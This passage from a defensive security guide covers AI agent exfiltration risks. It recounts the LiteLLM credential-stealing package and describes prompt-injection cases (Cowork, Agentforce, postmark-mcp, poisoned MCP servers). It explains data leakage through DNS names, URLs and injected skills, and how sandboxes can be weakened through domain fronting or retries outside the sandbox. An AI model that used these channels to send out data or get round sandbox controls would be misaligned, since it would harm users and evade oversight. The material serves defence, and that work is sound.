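The malicious code searched for access keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, remote-login keys, database passwords and credentials for Kubernetes (software that manages groups of servers). It also searched environment variables, where many programs keep secrets. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, a lookalike domain that LiteLLM does not own. The company FutureSearch reports in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* that the code could also spread through Kubernetes clusters.

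The code was inside the router program, so the attackers could in principle have rewritten tool calls as well. LiteLLM describes only the theft of credentials.

Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that PyPI quarantined them 2 hours and 32 minutes after upload, and that the first user report came after 1 hour and 19 minutes. If both periods began at 10:39, LiteLLM's would have ended before that first report. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI imposed the quarantine. LiteLLM itself tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check their systems.

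In that time, people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, which over 152 minutes would be

1,700 × 152 = 258,400.

About 46% of installs therefore fetched the newest version, presumably because nobody had pinned an older one. As with postmark-mcp, the number of downloads doesn't measure how many organisations were affected. Some of those affected may not have known they used LiteLLM, because other agent software and MCP servers install it as a component. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because that image pins its packages.

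LiteLLM replaced its publishing passwords, hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate, and released a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt system that separates the build steps. It also began signing its Docker images.

Later in the year, the project disclosed a flaw in its own code. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that anyone with a login to a LiteLLM router could make it send its provider keys to a server of their choice. LiteLLM released fixes in August. A team that ran an affected version for users it doesn't fully trust should replace those keys as well as update, because updating doesn't stop someone from using a key they have already taken.

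## How to narrow an outbound connection, and which cases that would have stopped

The triage team from the first section wants its agent to look up file hashes at one reputation service. If the team only adds the service's address to the allowlist, the agent can also upload files there and read anything strangers have posted. A narrower connection would allow one kind of request and one kind of response. Many of the necessary controls already exist in OpenAI's Codex, in Claude Code and in OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in a sandbox.

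### One route out, through a proxy

The team first blocks every outbound connection, then opens a single route to a proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox so that a manipulated agent can't rewrite the proxy's rules.

Many programs can be set to use a proxy, but a malicious program can ignore the setting, so the operating system has to remove every other route. On Linux, OpenShell runs the agent in a network namespace, a private set of network connections that leads only to the proxy. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices*, a program that ignores the proxy settings still can't reach anything else. Claude Code's sandbox also uses a namespace. Anthropic notes that, as a side effect, most database drivers can't connect even to an approved host, because they don't support proxies.

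OpenShell also checks which program is making the request. Each rule lists the programs it applies to, so the team can approve its lookup program without approving everything else in the sandbox. The proxy records a hash of each program on first use and refuses the connection if the file later changes. This catches a program replaced during a session, but not one that was malicious from the start.

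### What the proxy has to decrypt

As the Cowork case showed, a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can check only the host name. To check the method, path, access key or contents, a proxy has to terminate the encrypted session and decrypt the request.

The proxy does this by presenting its own certificate for the reputation service. The sandbox accepts the certificate because the team has configured it to trust the proxy. The proxy then relays requests between two encrypted sessions, as an LLM API router does, except that the team runs the proxy itself. Anyone who takes over the proxy can read everything that passes through it, so it should run on a well-protected machine.

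OpenShell decrypts web traffic by default, using a certificate authority that it creates for each sandbox. Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the host name. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could get around this check with domain fronting, where the unencrypted part of the connection names an approved host but the encrypted request is for a different one. An experimental setting makes the proxy decrypt traffic to insert access keys but doesn't add content filtering.

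### One host, one method, one path

Suppose the service publishes each report at an address that ends in "/files/" followed by the file's hash. The team's rule lets the lookup program send only GET requests, which are meant for reading, and only to paths of that form on that host. An upload normally uses a different method, POST, so the proxy refuses it even though the host is approved.

NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* demonstrates the same steps with GitHub. A request from a new sandbox fails because no rule allows it. After the user adds a read-only rule, the request succeeds, but an attempt to create an issue on the same host gets an error.

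The tutorial's rule sets the proxy to enforce the restriction. Without that setting, OpenShell logs a forbidden method or path but lets the request through. If a rule doesn't specify a protocol, OpenShell doesn't inspect the method or path. NVIDIA recommends starting in logging mode to learn what normal traffic looks like, which is reasonable as long as the team uses harmless test files and switches to enforcement before any confidential file enters the sandbox.

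An agent restricted to reading can still leak data through the web address it requests, as in the Agentforce case. *CapLite* (2026) proposes a defence for agents built on small models. The defence controls the web address even when a tool only reads, because fetching an address that an attacker chose is already an action.

### Checking the form of each request

OpenShell's path patterns match whole segments of an address, so a rule for "/files/" plus one segment would accept any text in place of the hash. The team needs its own stricter check that accepts exactly 64 hexadecimal characters and no additional parameters, although private data made to look like a hash would still pass.

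A better solution is to let the agent choose only a file. A small lookup program outside the sandbox accepts the number of a submitted file, computes the hash itself and sends the request. The agent can then send a message only through its choice of file. With 1,000 files in the queue, each choice carries at most

log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits,

compared with 256 bits in a hash that the agent writes itself.

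The team can remove even this channel by looking up every file when it arrives, before the agent starts work. The agent then reads the report stored with the file and needs no connection to the reputation service. This works well for triage, where every file needs the same lookup, but less well for an investigation in which the agent discovers new domain names and needs to look them up.

### Why name lookups need their own rule

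Before a program connects to a host, it normally looks up the host's network address through the domain name system (DNS). If the nearest DNS server doesn't have the address, the query usually goes on to a server that the domain's owner controls. A manipulated agent can put data in the name it looks up, and the owner receives that data even if the agent never opens a web connection. These queries don't pass through a proxy that handles only web requests.

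Allowing only trusted DNS servers, as NVIDIA recommends, solves this problem only if those servers refuse to look up unapproved names. An ordinary server forwards queries for them. Giving the sandbox no DNS access is simpler. The client sends the host name to the proxy, which checks it against the rules before looking up the address. The proxies in OpenShell and Claude Code both work in this order.

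The proxy also has to check the address that an approved name resolves to, because it could belong to an internal system. OpenShell rejects private addresses unless the team has listed them, and it always blocks the address where cloud machines can get access keys. Claude Code's proxy blocks that address too, but it lets an approved name lead to other machines on a company's internal network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls a similar check in Codex "best-effort" because the name could resolve to a different address when the connection opens. OpenAI advises teams that expect hostile DNS to add controls at a lower level of the network.

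### Keeping the access key in the proxy

The reputation service requires an access key, but the agent doesn't have to know it. NVIDIA's *Providers* explains how OpenShell gives the agent a meaningless placeholder instead. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key if the request's host, port and path match those assigned to the key. If the agent sends the placeholder to any other approved host, the proxy refuses the request.

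Claude Code offers a similar feature, called masking. Users should specify which hosts may receive each key, because otherwise the proxy will insert it into requests to every host on the allowlist.

A placeholder protects the team's key but doesn't prevent the agent from using someone else's. In the Cowork attack, the attacker supplied the key, so the request would have contained no placeholder to replace. In its advice on model providers, NVIDIA warns that if a team adds a provider's host to the ordinary rules, the agent could contact it with a stolen key. OpenShell therefore offers a separate internal address for model requests and adds the key there.

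The proxy in Docker's own sandboxes instead overwrites the part of the request that contains the key. If an attacker supplied a key there, the proxy would presumably replace it with the user's, and the data would go to the user's account. The triage team's proxy should also overwrite the key, or reject any request that already contains one.

The key should also have as few permissions as possible. NVIDIA recommends giving the agent only the credentials its current task requires, preferably short-lived ones.

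### Limits, logs and repeated tests

If the team receives about 200 files a day, a daily limit of 300 lookups allows for a busy day and stops an agent stuck in a loop. The team also has a reason to investigate if the agent reaches the limit. A program that looks up each file only once, on arrival, automatically enforces a tighter limit.

OpenShell logs each refused connection with its destination, the program that attempted it and the reason. The log leaves out requests that were allowed, so it doesn't support NVIDIA's conclusion that "nothing gets out silently". Cowork's proxy allowed the theft, so such a log would not have recorded it. The team should also record approved requests and check them for oddities, such as a lookup that doesn't match any submitted file. Codex exports activity logs only if users turn this on.

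Logs of refused requests need protection too. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses a formal model to show that an attacker who can read these requests, including their arguments, may learn private data from them. In that model, it is harmless to show the attacker only which tool the agent tried to use.

The team then repeats its validation with the connection open. It should try requests that should fail, including an upload, a malformed hash and a request with a key from another account, and check that each is refused and logged. It should repeat these tests whenever it changes a rule, updates the agent or proxy, or learns that the service has changed. Laboratories disclosed in 2026 that test environments they had assumed were isolated had reached real systems, so teams have to test the restrictions as well as the agent.

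Such a test can be misleading. In Claude Code, the agent has to run the test commands, because commands that the user types usually run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* says that in OpenShell, a new rule doesn't interrupt certain long-lived connections that are already open. A team that withdraws a permission should therefore close existing connections before testing whether the permission is gone.

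### What the products do by default

The products start with different restrictions, and each has a setting or fallback that can leave a user less protected than expected:

| Product | Default | What can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | Commands have no network access | Turning on network access without the separate proxy feature allows every destination |
| Codex in OpenAI's cloud | The agent has no internet access while it works, but setup scripts do | A user can select an allowlist that covers all domains |
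| Claude Code's sandbox | Off; once it is on, the list of approved domains is empty | If a required component is missing, commands run without the sandbox |
| OpenShell | The proxy blocks every destination without a rule | Method and path rules only log violations until the user changes the setting |

In Codex, a user has to turn on both network access and the proxy feature, because the proxy feature doesn't grant network access. If the user turns on only network access, the allowlist has no effect. For the cloud version, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option that limits the agent to HTTP methods meant for reading. Cloud environments also remove secrets after setup, before the agent starts.

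Claude Code's sandbox restricts shell commands and the programs they start, but local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access, and Claude's built-in tool for fetching web pages follows separate rules. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost any file on the computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. Whether the user has to approve the retry depends on the settings, and a stricter mode disables these retries.

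To restrict MCP servers as well, a user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes the runtime as a beta preview and warns that any of these environments can leak data if it has an outbound connection.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Restricting what an agent can request doesn't make the answers safe to read. With a reputation report, for example, ordinary code can extract the verdict and the number of detections, and discard strangers' comments before the agent sees them.

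If the useful information is in prose, the team can use a second model to read it. This model has no tools, access keys or private files, and it can return only fixed fields, such as a choice between "harmless", "malicious" and "unknown". A prompt injection might still make it choose the wrong verdict, but it can't pass on an instruction to close other cases. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes this kind of restriction, in which the model that reads untrusted content may send approved types of data, but never free text, to the model that acts.

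The rule about private files matters as much as the rule about tools. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, an agent gives its reader an email and the user's private notes and asks it to draft a reply. A prompt injection in the email makes the reader copy the notes into the draft. The agent then sends the draft as planned, so the notes reach the attacker even though the reader never called a tool.

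Fixed fields also don't prevent an attacker from supplying a false value. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. An agent that follows the user's plan exactly will still pay the attacker.

### What separation costs

SPA tries to prevent both kinds of attack. It handles each request in this order:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and the available tools, and writes a complete plan before any tool runs.
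2. A program labels every value in the plan by how private it is and how far the agent can trust it.
3. The program rejects the plan if private data would go to an unauthorised destination, or if untrusted data would control an action that requires trusted data.
4. Another program carries out the approved plan without adding, removing or reordering steps. The planning model never sees the results.

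The agent doesn't try again after a rejection, because repeated attempts could give hostile content a way to influence the plan.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks while some of the material they read contains prompt injections. With the data checks on, none of the attacks succeeded. When they extended the benchmark to tasks spanning several requests, 0.2% of attacks succeeded.

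The checks also blocked much of the legitimate work. On AgentDojo, the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, so the agent lost

(53.0 − 29.0) / 53.0 ≈ 45%

of the tasks it could otherwise complete. On the extended version, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. The comparison is with SPA when its checks were off, not with an ordinary agent, so these figures measure the cost of the checks rather than of the whole design. The attack results come from one standard type of attack. They probably say less about SPA's security than its design does, because hostile text can't change a plan that the agent has already fixed.

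Girrens and Wang attribute most of the lost tasks to plans that used untrusted data in actions requiring trusted data. The triage agent would have this problem because it closes or escalates cases partly based on what an outside service reports, which a strict check would reject. The team could let the agent escalate a case based on an outside report but require the team's own evidence, or an analyst's review, before closing one. An agent with such a narrow job might lose fewer tasks than a general assistant, since the team can decide in advance which fields may affect which actions.

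Some other designs give the agent more freedom. Before the agent reads any results, *CapLite* fixes the actions that will change something, but it lets the agent adapt its read-only lookups as it learns more. Values that decide who receives something must come from the user's request, so this would rule out the account number in the invoice.

*Twin Agent* (2026) lets the reader send short free-text hints after a detector has checked them for prompt injections. The paper calls this "secure-by-design", but that depends on its assumption that attackers will struggle to write a short injection that both passes the detector and misleads the acting model. Because automated searches have been effective at evading other detectors, fixed fields seem safer where the task allows them.

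A reader doesn't protect against a poisoned tool description if the planning model sees the description directly. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) proposes dividing the tools into two groups and having the model plan with each group separately, so that a description in one group can't influence how the model uses tools in the other. Two checks then compare the chosen action with the user's request. If the action fails, the system moves the chosen tool to the other group and plans again.

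### Local data, local models and human approval

The team could avoid lookups by keeping a copy of the reputation data. If the service offers its list of malicious hashes for download, a list of 100 million SHA-256 hashes would take up

100,000,000 × 32 bytes = 3.2 GB,

which fits easily on an ordinary computer. The service then learns nothing about individual files. The team can also test its agent on the exact data that the agent will use, which it can't do with a live service. A separate program with no access to case files can download the updates. But if it does so every night, the agent will miss anything reported since then, and new malware is when the team most needs current information. A copied list can also contain false entries.

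Codex's web search falls between a local copy and a live connection. By default, it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of visiting the sites. The owner of a malicious site therefore can't collect data from the addresses the agent opens. OpenAI still handles the search and warns that the results may contain prompt injections. When a user gives Codex full access to the computer, search switches to live results by default.

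A local model keeps the agent's context away from the model provider and any router. OpenShell can send model requests to Ollama or LM Studio, programs that run models on the user's own hardware. NVIDIA advises teams that want to prevent this disclosure to use a local model and block outside model providers. The context can still leave through other tools, and a local model can follow a prompt injection just as a hosted one can. In the Talos comparison, the local model also did less thorough work.

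Human approval can stop actions that fixed rules don't cover, but only if the prompt shows the relevant details. A prompt for an upload should show the file and the recipient, because the host name alone would not reveal whose account the file is going to. Codex always requires approval for an MCP tool that is labeled destructive, but a malicious server can leave out the label. For the triage agent, approval would be most useful for rare decisions with clear consequences, such as uploading a file or closing a case that another tool has flagged as malicious.

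How long an approval lasts also matters. NVIDIA advises against stored approvals, but a destination that an operator approves in OpenShell stays open until someone deletes the sandbox. Claude Code lets users approve a host for the current session or for future sessions too. These choices reduce the number of prompts but leave a connection open after the task that needed it has ended.

### Controls against the seven cases

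The table below shows the estimated effect of each control in the seven cases. "Stops" means that the control would have prevented the harm described in the case, and "limits" means that it would have prevented only part of that harm or only some versions of it. Nobody has tested these combinations, so the entries are judgements based on how each case worked. They assume that the team configured each control correctly and applied it to MCP servers as well as to the agent. "Request rules" include checks on the method, path and contents. "Keys set by proxy" means that the proxy replaces or rejects any key from the agent.

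| Case | Host allowlist | Request rules | Keys set by proxy | Separate reader | Local data | Local model | Human approval | Pinning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware-analysis lab | No effect | Limits | No effect | No effect | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect |
| Claude Cowork | No effect | Stops | Stops | Limits | No effect | Stops | Limits | No effect |
| Salesforce Agentforce | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
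| Poisoned descriptions and responses | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | Limits | Limits |
| postmark-mcp | No effect | Stops | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits |
| Flawed MCP servers | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | No effect | Limits | No effect |
| Malicious LLM API routers | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | No effect | Stops | Limits | Limits |

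In the malware-analysis lab, private material can reach both VirusTotal and the model provider. Request rules can block uploads to VirusTotal, but they can't block the text that the model needs. Running the model locally would keep that text from the provider but wouldn't stop uploads to VirusTotal, so the team would need both measures.

For Cowork, a request rule would have had to allow model calls but refuse file uploads to the same host. A local model would have helped only if Anthropic had then taken its API off the allowlist. The separate reader is harder to judge. It should have worked if the malicious file had been an ordinary document, but PromptArmor's victim supplied it as a skill, a set of instructions for Claude to follow. A design that trusts the user's instructions might have trusted the skill too.

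In the Agentforce case, the employee's browser sent the data, so restrictions on the agent's own requests would not have stopped it. A separate reader would have reduced the sales lead to a few fixed fields, which could not have carried a request for other leads' email addresses. But it would also have made the employee's actual request difficult to fulfill, because the agent has to know a lead's questions to answer them.

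Whether request rules would have stopped postmark-mcp depends on what the proxy checks. The malicious server used the right host, method and path, so a rule that checked only those would have let the hidden copy through. A rule that listed the permitted email fields and left out BCC would have blocked it. That would have worked only if the server ran behind the proxy, and Claude Code, for example, doesn't put local MCP servers there by default.

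A separate reader limits the harm from poisoned responses but doesn't eliminate it, because a false verdict can still fit into a fixed field. With local data, the team has time to check the answers but no way to recognise every false one.

An allowlist for the agent alone does little against flawed MCP servers, because the server makes the forbidden request. An allowlist for the server's own process can block internal addresses, but it doesn't fix a database query that contains extra commands. The Windsurf attack calls for preventing the agent from editing the file that lists its MCP servers, a control the table leaves out. NVIDIA considers this control mandatory and says users shouldn't be able to approve an exception. Claude Code's sandbox blocks shell commands from changing that file in a project.

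The separate reader doesn't protect against a malicious router, which can rewrite the plan before the agent receives it. An allowlist and request rules can still block some of the resulting actions, and keeping keys in the proxy leaves fewer secrets in the context for the router to copy. Pinning would have kept out the hijacked LiteLLM versions, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest reseller. Running the model locally removes the router, and a team that needs a hosted model can connect to it directly or use an attested router.
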